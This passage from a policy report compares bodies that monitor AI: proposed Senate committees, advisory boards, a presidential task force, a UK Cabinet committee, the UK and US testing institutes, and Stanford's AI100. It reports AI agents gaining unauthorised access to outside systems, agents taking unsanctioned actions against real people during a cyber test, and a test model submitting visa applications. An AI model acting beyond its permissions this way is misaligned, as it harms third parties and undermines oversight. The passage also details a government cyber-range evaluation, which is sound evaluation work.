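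The requests for a more durable body came from the Senate. On 9 September 2026, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the leaders of both parties for a bipartisan select committee on AI, starting with the Congress that meets in January 2027. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar request on 24 September. He wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). National security, biotechnology, energy, communications, financial markets and employment belong to different committees. Luján thought task forces, caucuses and working groups had taught lawmakers about AI but could not do the sustained oversight expected of a standing institution.

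Luján cited incidents from July in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and tests by UK AISI in which frontier models took unsanctioned actions against people and organisations. He added that Congress should not assume every prediction about AI would come true. His committee would hold hearings, bring in technical experts, coordinate work across the Senate and recommend policies. MeriTalk noted that Luján had not specified in his letter who would sit on the committee or what its jurisdiction would be.

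John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, raised the idea again on 19 November in a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen. Hickenlooper (2026) wanted the Senate to consider a select committee with enough "power and resources" to keep up with the technology, though he gave no figures for staff or money. Van Hollen replied three days later that he preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers.

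The choice of form affects both what a committee can do and who has to agree to it.

| | Standing committee | Select committee | Joint committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | One chamber, in its permanent rules | One chamber, by resolution | Both chambers together |
| Can it subpoena witnesses and documents? | Yes | If its resolution grants the power | If its founding text grants the power |
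| Can it send bills to the chamber? | Yes | If its resolution grants the power | Rarely |
| Existing example | Senate Commerce Committee | Senate Intelligence Committee | Joint Committee on Taxation |

A committee's chair controls its agenda and hearings, usually holds the power to issue subpoenas, and decides which bills get a vote (The Rio Times, *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026). A select committee on AI could have all of these powers or very few. The Senate Intelligence Committee, a select committee that dates from 1976, can compel testimony and send bills to the full Senate. The Senate's Special Committee on Aging can investigate but cannot send bills forward. Both have lasted for decades, so a select committee need not be temporary.

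Van Hollen's joint committee would have some advantages for monitoring AI. The Joint Committee on Taxation has a permanent staff of economists and lawyers who estimate the effects of tax bills for both parties and both chambers, and a similar staff for AI could keep working when a chair changed. But Van Hollen meant his committee to complement the existing ones without taking over their legislative responsibilities, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). It could therefore develop proposals, but another committee would have to turn them into law.

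Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", WFTV reported. This is a fair objection to a select committee with exclusive control of AI bills. Commerce already has staff, jurisdiction and experience, and a new committee could spend its first year arguing about which bills belonged to it. However, Luján, Hickenlooper and Van Hollen had all proposed something weaker. A committee weak enough to satisfy the existing chairs might do little more than hold additional hearings. Its main value would then be its staff, who could follow developments that cut across the other committees. None of the three had said how many people that would take.

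Some senators outside the Republican Party were also reluctant to share control. Ron Wyden, the incoming Democratic chair of the Finance Committee, said he wanted to see the details. Bernie Sanders, an independent who expected to chair the health and labour committee, did not immediately endorse the idea. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to succeed Cruz at Commerce, had published her own framework for AI in October and would have as much reason as Cruz to protect the committee's role.

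The sponsors also need Republican votes, because opponents can prolong debate on a Senate resolution unless 60 senators vote to end it, and Democrats will have 56 seats. Luján wrote to the leaders of both parties and asked for a bipartisan committee. Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates in the Democratic leadership contest, and among the committee's benefits he included "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" to act in their interests. That was a natural pitch to make in the contest, but it is a poor way to found an institution that has to survive the next Republican majority.

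Schumer defeated Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December 2026, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. Two days later he announced his leadership team for the new Congress without mentioning a committee on AI. The list in the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) includes Luján as vice chair of outreach, but it covers party posts, not Senate committees, so the omission is weak evidence of Schumer's intentions. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had still not decided by 4 December whether to create an AI committee. Schumer's office said that he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs of the existing committees. The work will stay with those committees unless lawmakers decide to create a new one.

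Another proposal is for a temporary commission. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced a bill for a commission on AI and work, led by ten members of Congress. It would publish a report on expected changes in employment within seven months of the bill's enactment and final recommendations within 13, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. A deadline suits the recommendations, since Congress could act on a package of training and tax measures once, but someone would have to check the employment forecast against later figures, after the commission had finished.

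A congressional committee learns mainly from witnesses and documents. A select committee with subpoena power could demand a developer's internal test results, which an advisory committee can only request. The select committee's members would still need technical staff or a testing institute to tell them whether the developer had run the right tests.

### Advisory committees

The U.S. Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* requires it to advise the president on subjects including employment, law, the state of AI science and progress towards artificial general intelligence. The committee must report to the president and several congressional committees at least once every three years. Congress also exempted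 it from the usual rule that federal advisory committees expire after two years unless the government renews them.

The committee's working arrangements were much weaker than its claim to permanence on paper. The *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put the committee's operating costs at about $750,000 a year, with staff time equal to two full-time jobs. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, supplied that support. The committee had between nine and 35 members, who served without pay and had to meet at least twice a year. The commerce secretary chose them and could remove them at will. A NIST official had to approve every meeting and agenda.

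The members could learn only what experts were willing to tell them and what they could read for themselves. They had no power to test a model, compel a company to answer or make rules. They regularly issued findings and recommendations, including one from October 2023 on institutions to support safer AI (NIST, 2025). On 28 January 2025, a week after Donald Trump returned to office, the committee voted to send him ten priorities for AI policy (FedScoop, 2025).

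By July 2026 there was little public sign of activity. According to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, no meetings were scheduled, nominations for new members were open, and a list of current members was available on written request. The committee may have been between terms, and the law that created it remained in force. But three years is a long interval between reports on AI, and a committee that rarely meets between them cannot do much monitoring.

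A statute can keep a committee in existence while leaving the president free to dismiss its members. The Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board rested only on executive authority. In 2025 the department listed it for termination after Trump ordered officials to identify unnecessary advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. NAIAC, which had a statute, avoided termination. The National Science Board, which Congress created in 1950 to advise on science and engineering policy, also had a statute, but in April 2026 the White House dismissed members of the board by email with immediate effect, the Associated Press reported. The administration also dismissed the members of two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to the American Institute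 of Physics.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine face less of this risk because they are private organisations and choose their own committee members. They have planned a standing committee to follow AI technologies and their consequences, with particular attention to national competitiveness, national security and the responsibilities of AI researchers. The committee would choose its own topics, as Peterson had wanted OTA to do. It could hold discussions, arrange workshops, consult experts quickly or begin a full consensus study, in which a group of experts agrees on its findings.

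The National Academies' *Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Emerging Impacts* page still described the committee as "in formation" in January 2026. The Academies' *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science* gave the same status for a second committee in September. Independence from ministers has drawbacks for the Academies, which need sponsors for much of their work and cannot oblige a developer to share anything. Congress could help by commissioning and paying for more technology assessments from them, an option the Congressional Research Service listed in 2020. Congress would then choose the subject of each assessment.

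### Task forces and Cabinet committees

Senior officials have the power that advisers often lack, but they have little time. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he had told officials to call "super intelligence". Its four leaders already had demanding jobs. Jay Clayton, the chair, is the director of national intelligence, and the others are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a defence undersecretary and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

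The force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. By then it must report to Trump on subjects including AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At the meeting, members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they did not discuss new laws or rules.

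The force can probably learn things that NAIAC could not, because its chair oversees the intelligence agencies and its members include the vice president and the defence secretary. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The first case the force took up was a test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed reports, but the warning did not create a legal duty to report. The charter reportedly asks the force to examine whether such a duty should exist.

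The force makes recommendations to the president but, unusually, its leaders also run agencies that can investigate companies, buy AI systems or change how the government hires experts. They could therefore act on some findings without waiting for Congress, though only within those agencies' existing powers.

The force's future depends almost entirely on Trump. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The 120-day deadline is for the report, and the force could continue after it as a standing body. That would require someone to keep the incident reports, compare them over time and stay in post after Clayton and his colleagues left. The reporting system is the part most worth preserving, because a record of near misses becomes more useful every year and the report's advice will soon be out of date.

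Britain chose a committee with more direct authority. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. Unlike an advisory committee, it can settle disputes between departments, approve bills for Parliament or agree on a negotiating position. Other ministers will find this committee's conclusions hard to ignore because the prime minister chairs it.

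A prime minister can create such a committee without a law, and can close it or change its members just as easily. It meets in private, so Parliament and outside researchers would not normally see the evidence behind its decisions. Permanent civil servants prepare its papers and stay when ministers leave, which gives it more continuity than its membership suggests. But by convention ministers cannot see the papers of a previous government from another party, so officials would have to brief new ministers afresh after a change of government. Ministers of any party would have to rely on people who have tested a new model to find out what it can do. In Britain, these are chiefly the staff of UK AISI.

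## Government testing institutes, their staff and money

On 1 December 2026, the day after Burnham's office announced the Cabinet committee, UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. Two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network in every run they finished. The test is a good guide to how a testing institute spends its money, because its building time, running costs and mistakes are all public.

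### How an institute tests a model

Staff begin by choosing a specific threat, because nobody can test a model for danger in general. UK AISI's research includes cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and AI systems that evade human control. In this test, staff checked whether a model could defeat the defences of a well-protected company without human help. Skilled hackers are scarce, and a model that could do this would make their skill much cheaper.

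The staff then turn the threat into a task whose result they can check. For hacking, they use cyber ranges, which UK AISI describes as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real systems. An earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended company with a way in planted by the range's builders. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

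Zero Energy, the new range, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many of the practices that security experts recommend and has no deliberately planted weaknesses. UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. A model passes if it gains administrative control of the research part of the network, so staff can score each run without dispute.

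The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, refuses the task or runs out of time. UK AISI therefore tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and let them work for many hours. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Earlier UK AISI research had found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might still have improved the results, so they are a minimum, and a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one.

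The results mean little until the staff compare them with something. Here they compared three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its perfect score does not prove that it would always succeed. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would pass all 12 about one time in 20. But the gap between the old model and the two new ones is far too wide to be luck. The results also surprised the testers, who had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

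UK AISI grades some of its smaller hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, which policymakers may find easier to interpret. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent ministry. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, a task that calls for up to ten years' experience. UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker with Zero Energy, which would have needed an uplift study like the one on the fictional model Larch.

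Finally, the staff report their findings and the test conditions. UK AISI published a summary and a technical report, and concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' cyber capability. The NCSC published advice for organisations alongside them. UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and the model was already available to the public when the results came out.

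Many conditions made the task easier. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. The staff had also turned off one standard Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. But Zero Energy had no real users making mistakes and none of the neglected old equipment that real companies accumulate. The NCSC thought the network might be more secure than many live ones. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into "any hardened organization today", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

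Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers had intended, though no login credentials. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

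The staff ran every evaluation with the internet switched off. In an earlier exercise, they had tested seven models over 122 runs on two ranges and allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Some of the AI agents then took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, an incident that Luján cited in his letter to Senate leaders. A range without internet access is safer but less realistic. With or without internet access, a testing institute needs security engineers as well as people who understand AI.

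### What the two institutes spend

At the median prices, the 23 successful runs of Zero Energy would have cost about $6,700 in model usage. The five months of skilled work beforehand must have cost far more, and that work has already lost some of its value. Once a model solves a range every time, a better model can only solve it faster or more cheaply, so an institute has to keep paying people to build new tests.

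UK AISI has a fairly secure budget. DSIT (2025) set aside £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". A fixed sum buys less each year as salaries rise, and models are becoming harder to test. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gives no period for the money. If the institute spent it evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget would be £100 million a year. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, so its budget understates what it has to work with.

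CAISI has far less, though published figures for its money range from $10 million to $100 million a year because they measure different things.

| Yearly amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for 2026, and for each of the two years before |
| About $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million federal technology loan |
| $20 million | The limit that H.R. 9363, a House bill, would set from 2027 |
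| $100 million | What Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the centre will need |

Only the $10 million is regular income. The loan covers two years and comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for technology projects. The $20 million would be an authorisation, which allows Congress to spend up to that amount. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and a future majority could appropriate nothing, as Congress did when it stopped funding OTA in 1995.

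The $20 million figure reflects a procedural rule more than the cost of testing. House members cannot authorise more than a ceiling set by the chamber's Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Obernolte, a California Republican, called this amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, a wider House draft on AI would authorise $300 million over three years, which also comes to $100 million a year.

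Press comparisons between the two institutes disagree for the same reason. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, or eight times the American appropriation. The older British figure of £66 million is about $88 million, almost six times CAISI's $15 million including the loan. Both comparisons are fair, but neither includes Britain's extra £120 million.

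Obernolte's $100 million would therefore put CAISI at roughly the British level. Nobody has published a calculation showing that this is the right amount. If a tester costs $400,000 a year, including salary, office and equipment, $10 million pays for 25 testers and nothing else, $20 million for 50 and $100 million for 250. An institute with 25 testers could test a few models on existing ranges, but would struggle to build a new range every few months while also covering biology and chemistry.

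### Staff and output

UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff two years later. According to DSIT, its testing team was the largest of any government-backed AI body in December 2025. Transformer said the institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests the American centre has a few dozen technical people.

UK AISI has also published much more than CAISI. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In October 2026 it published at least five pieces of work, on subjects ranging from the safeguards in biological models to the security of its own tests. CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in late 2025, but in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing such reports.

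Counting publications is therefore unfair to CAISI, whose staff have continued testing. In July the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. UK AISI published the result. The documents that developers publish with new models are a better measure. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems that the companies left out, especially classified ones, but the companies had no obvious reason to credit one government and omit the other.

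The British staff also work closer to ministers. Computer Weekly reported that the government moved the institute from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was already an adviser to the prime minister.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

CAISI has no founding law. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. MeriTalk reported that in January Obernolte called it "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency. On 18 June he and four colleagues introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

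The House Science Committee approved the bill a week later by 29 votes to none, in a package of ten AI and data-centre bills. As of August, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, listed no later action. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The unanimous vote should make that easier, although the committee postponed the hardest question, how to fund the bill.

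The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish the centre within NIST, the standards institute that already houses CAISI. Members voted on an amended version of this text. The centre's staff would evaluate American and foreign models, track how far foreign adversaries are behind or ahead, and help write voluntary standards. The director could send findings directly to the National Security Council, and the secretary would report to Congress each year on the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages.

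The same text would give the centre no power over companies. Developers would submit models for testing by voluntary agreement, and the director could not make or enforce rules. The centre could publish information from a company only with its consent, and no American government, federal or local, could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would probably share more on these terms. But if a developer confidentially showed the centre a serious fault, regulators would need other evidence of it before acting.

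The law would also expire five years after enactment. Until then, it would stop a commerce secretary from closing the centre, which is more protection than CAISI has now. Transformer expected this stability to help with recruitment too, and some people would surely rather join an office whose existence is settled until the early 2030s. However, the text does not protect the director from dismissal.

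Lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre out of NIST. The June text only allows the secretary to study whether the centre should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department or join another one there. The wider House draft would take it out of NIST and have it license and oversee private auditors of AI models, a role close to the one Ball wanted for a public commission. Some members have considered the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, and its leaders might resist a finding that would delay a profitable product. Energy has national security laboratories and supercomputers that would be useful for classified tests.

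Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wants the centre to concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. That is a reasonable argument for keeping it at NIST, since NIST specialises in measurement and a move would take up months of a small staff's time. The argument is less convincing if the government mainly wants urgent tests of dangerous models, because NIST's usual work is slower and its staff have no special knowledge of weapons. But a new parent department would not solve CAISI's most pressing problem, which is how few testers it can hire with $10 million.

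### Competing with industry pay

Government cannot match what AI companies pay. Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The June text of H.R. 9363 would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service rules, with a pay limit tied to the vice president's salary. That pay might attract a senior researcher already willing to take a cut, but the leading developers pay their best people far more. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person limit and then withdrew that amendment as well.

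Government institutes have hired people who held senior roles at AI companies, which suggests that pay is not the only thing that matters to recruits. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she joined UK AISI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, its chief scientist and research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. However, these examples leave out anyone who turned an institute down. CAISI has also lost staff. Low pay may have driven some of them away, but they had other reasons to leave in a year when the White House removed a new director after four days.

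Kratsios's answer is to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", after which they would return to industry or research. How well this works depends on the length of the tour. If 40 testers each needed three months to get a security clearance and learn the tools, an institute using one-year tours would lose a quarter of their time to preparation and have to recruit 40 people a year. With two-year tours, it would lose an eighth and recruit 20. A one-year recruit would have nine working months, enough to help build one range like Zero Energy and begin another. The institute would also need some permanent staff who remember why the last range was built as it was and which mistakes to avoid. A tester who expects to return to a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it.

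Institutes can do more with the same staff by sharing work. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and exchange experts, and later that year they jointly evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. UK AISI offers Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and dozens of ready-made tests for free, so a small institute need not write its own. H.R. 9363 would allow CAISI to continue such exchanges with friendly countries.

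Sharing can spread errors. If five governments had adopted Zero Energy before anyone noticed the setup error, all five would have overestimated the strength of their evidence that models could break in from outside. Governments also keep some of what they know about weapons and attacks from each other, so each will want a few experts of its own.

Tours of duty and shared tools are probably enough for an institute that tests a few models a year by established methods. They are less suited to inventing new tests, which takes months of work by people who know why the old ones failed. UK AISI has shown that a government can hire such people without matching company pay, but it had about £60 million a year, and CAISI has never had a comparable budget.

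### Institutes in other countries

Japan placed its AI safety institute in a government agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea put its own in a state-funded electronics research institute. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, about C$10 million a year, which is less than CAISI receives. Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and evaluation methods with UK AISI. Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June 2026.

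Several of these bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods. A joint exercise published a year earlier tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Such exercises give small institutes practice they could not easily get on their own, and let teams check whether they get the same answer when testing the same model.

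In 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its national AI safety institute. India planned to spread its institute's work across several universities and research bodies. A university can hire researchers without using civil-service pay scales, and its doctoral students are a steady supply of future testers. But secrets are harder to keep at a university, and developers and intelligence agencies may be unwilling to send their most sensitive material there.

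## University schools, programmes and endowed centres

Governments that want to hire AI testers usually rely on universities to train them. Universities also study AI, and at least one has promised to continue doing so for a century. Different kinds of university body do this training and research.

A degree-granting school produces trained graduates every year for as long as students keep applying, but it is slow to start. If a university approves a two-year master's degree in 2026 and admits its first students in 2027, they graduate in 2029.

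A grant-funded research programme keeps its research current, because its director can hire specialists within months and drop a topic that no longer matters. An endowed centre can plan long-term work, such as repeating a study in 2036, but its income is usually small.

### Stanford's One Hundred Year Study

The longest commitment is Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked an ad hoc panel of experts to consider the field's long-term future. After the panel's final meeting in February 2009, Horvitz thought many of its questions were too big for a single study, so in early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford, which accepted it that June. Horvitz (2014) explained in *Reflections and Framing*, the study's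 founding memo, that he chose a university as the "most stable and nurturing host".

Horvitz and his wife, Mary, paid for the study, according to Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015). The memo gives no figure for the endowment. In the slides for a talk, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) described the study as "endowed to continue for as long as Stanford exists".

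AI100 has a standing committee with rotating members, which sets the questions, looks after the programme and recruits an ad hoc study panel every five years. Each panel works for about a year and publishes a report. The panels succeed one another much as presidential science committees have, except that nobody has to decide each time whether to create the next one. Horvitz wanted Stanford to keep a public archive of the reports and the deliberations behind them, so that later panels could see how earlier ones had reached their conclusions.

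According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), the organisers had expected to spend several years shaping the project, but they shortened the schedule because AI attracted so much public attention within months. Barbara Grosz chaired the standing committee, and Peter Stone chaired the 17-member first panel. The panel chose its topics in online discussions and drafted much of the text in one day.

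Haste narrowed the scope of *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016. The report covered eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, healthcare and employment. The panel left out military uses, and Grosz and Stone admitted that its members came from too few countries and disciplines. The report's first policy recommendation, which AI100 has republished with annotations, was to build technical expertise in AI "at all levels of government". This recommendation is close to the first premise of the argument for standing bodies, and it came five years before Whittlestone and Clark's proposal.

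The panel did less well at judging how general AI would become. It described AI systems as specialised tools that each took years of research to build. In 2018 Grosz and Stone still wrote that a "general purpose AI" capability "remains science fiction". They argued that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, so success at one is little evidence of success at the other. ChatGPT came out four years later, and by 2026 the chair of the latest panel, Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, was describing general-purpose AI tools as an everyday reality for millions of people.

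The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, was written by a panel of 17 chaired by Littman (2022) and appeared in 2021. It answered 14 questions and concluded that AI had made a major leap from the laboratory into people's lives, which made it more urgent to understand the possible harm. The standing committee had asked for a report that later panels could build on, and proposed 12 "standing questions" for each of them to answer again. The report quotes Horvitz's remark that it takes at least two points to define a line. By that measure, AI100 could not trace a trend until its third report, because the first panel had not worked from the standing questions.

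The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Its panel of 12 answered the standing questions and examined two further subjects in depth. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists 12 takeaways, including that a small number of American and Chinese organisations control frontier development, that military AI is already transforming active conflicts, and that the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI. The panel also wrote that risks once dismissed as pure science fiction were now emerging.

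Some of the panel's economic judgements were open to challenge within weeks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thought that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for frontier models had become too expensive. It also concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". That same month, Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) put the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter, 118 per cent more than a year earlier, and found that AI revenue had grown faster than investment. Both accounts may be right, since revenue can grow fast and still fall short of costs. But companies that could afford no more would hardly have doubled their spending.

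The best argument for AI100 is that it revisits its mistakes, which a commission that dissolves after its report never has to do. According to *AI100* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which administers the study, Wooldridge spent part of a Stanford seminar in November reviewing the 2021 panel's predictions. He asked why experts in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go. The 2016 panel saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. By 2024 Horvitz and three past, present and future chairs of the standing committee were asking researchers to prioritise the study of catastrophic outcomes, including engineered pathogens and an irrevocable loss of human control (*Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024).

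AI100's continuity did not make its forecasts right. Each panel consisted largely of established AI researchers, who tended to share their field's assumptions. Because AI100 is an assessment body, its panels can be only as well informed as the research they read. It reports once every five years, and the 2026 panel warned readers that "this report will be out of date by the time you read it".

### The AI Index

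AI100's organisers saw early on that five years was a long gap between reports, so after the first one they started the AI Index to fill it. The Index's first steering committee included Jack Clark, who later co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The Index tracks the volume of AI activity, technical progress and effects on society. It is now separate from AI100, though HAI houses both.

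Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition, runs to about 400 pages, with chapters on research, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. This is monitoring in the strict sense, the kind of work that academic careers reward least. A young researcher gets more credit for creating a new measure than for updating an old one for the ninth time, although the update may be more useful to a government.

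Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says that officials use the Index, and it also mentions briefings for Accenture, IBM, Wells Fargo and Fidelity. This success is self-reported, and the report names no law or decision that the Index had changed.

Stanford's Digital Economy Lab has built dashboards that track how AI adoption is altering employment and job growth, as Stanford HAI described in October 2026. These suit a labour ministry better than a yearly report does, because hiring can change within a few months.

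### Schools of computing

On 15 October 2018 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a new college with an initial commitment of $1 billion. MIT planned to add 50 faculty members, open the college in September 2019 and focus on "responsible and ethical" uses of AI, according to AFP's *MIT unveils new $1 bn college for artificial intelligence* (2018). A large part of the money came from Stephen Schwarzman, co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, and the college is named after him.

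A college of computing like MIT's is very hard to close, because it has its own building and the university would have to find places for its tenured professors and current students. But being hard to close does not make it an evaluation body. Nobody there has to report each year on what frontier models can do, and professors choose their own research. The college would still be doing its job if all 50 of MIT's new professors worked on robotics and chip design.

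MIT contributes to evaluation indirectly, through its graduates. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) points out that universities educate the people who make AI policy and build AI systems. How many MIT graduates go into public service depends largely on what other jobs are available, which MIT doesn't control.

Some universities have since founded similar schools. The University of South Florida opened a college of AI, cybersecurity and computing in 2025 after a gift of $40 million. The University of Wisconsin's regents voted in December 2025 to create a College of Computing and Artificial Intelligence at Madison, with an opening planned for July 2026. Both are mainly for teaching computing. A testing institute could recruit from them, but it would have to teach the recruits how to design an uplift study or build a cyber range, unless the colleges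 added courses on evaluation.

### Centres that live on grants

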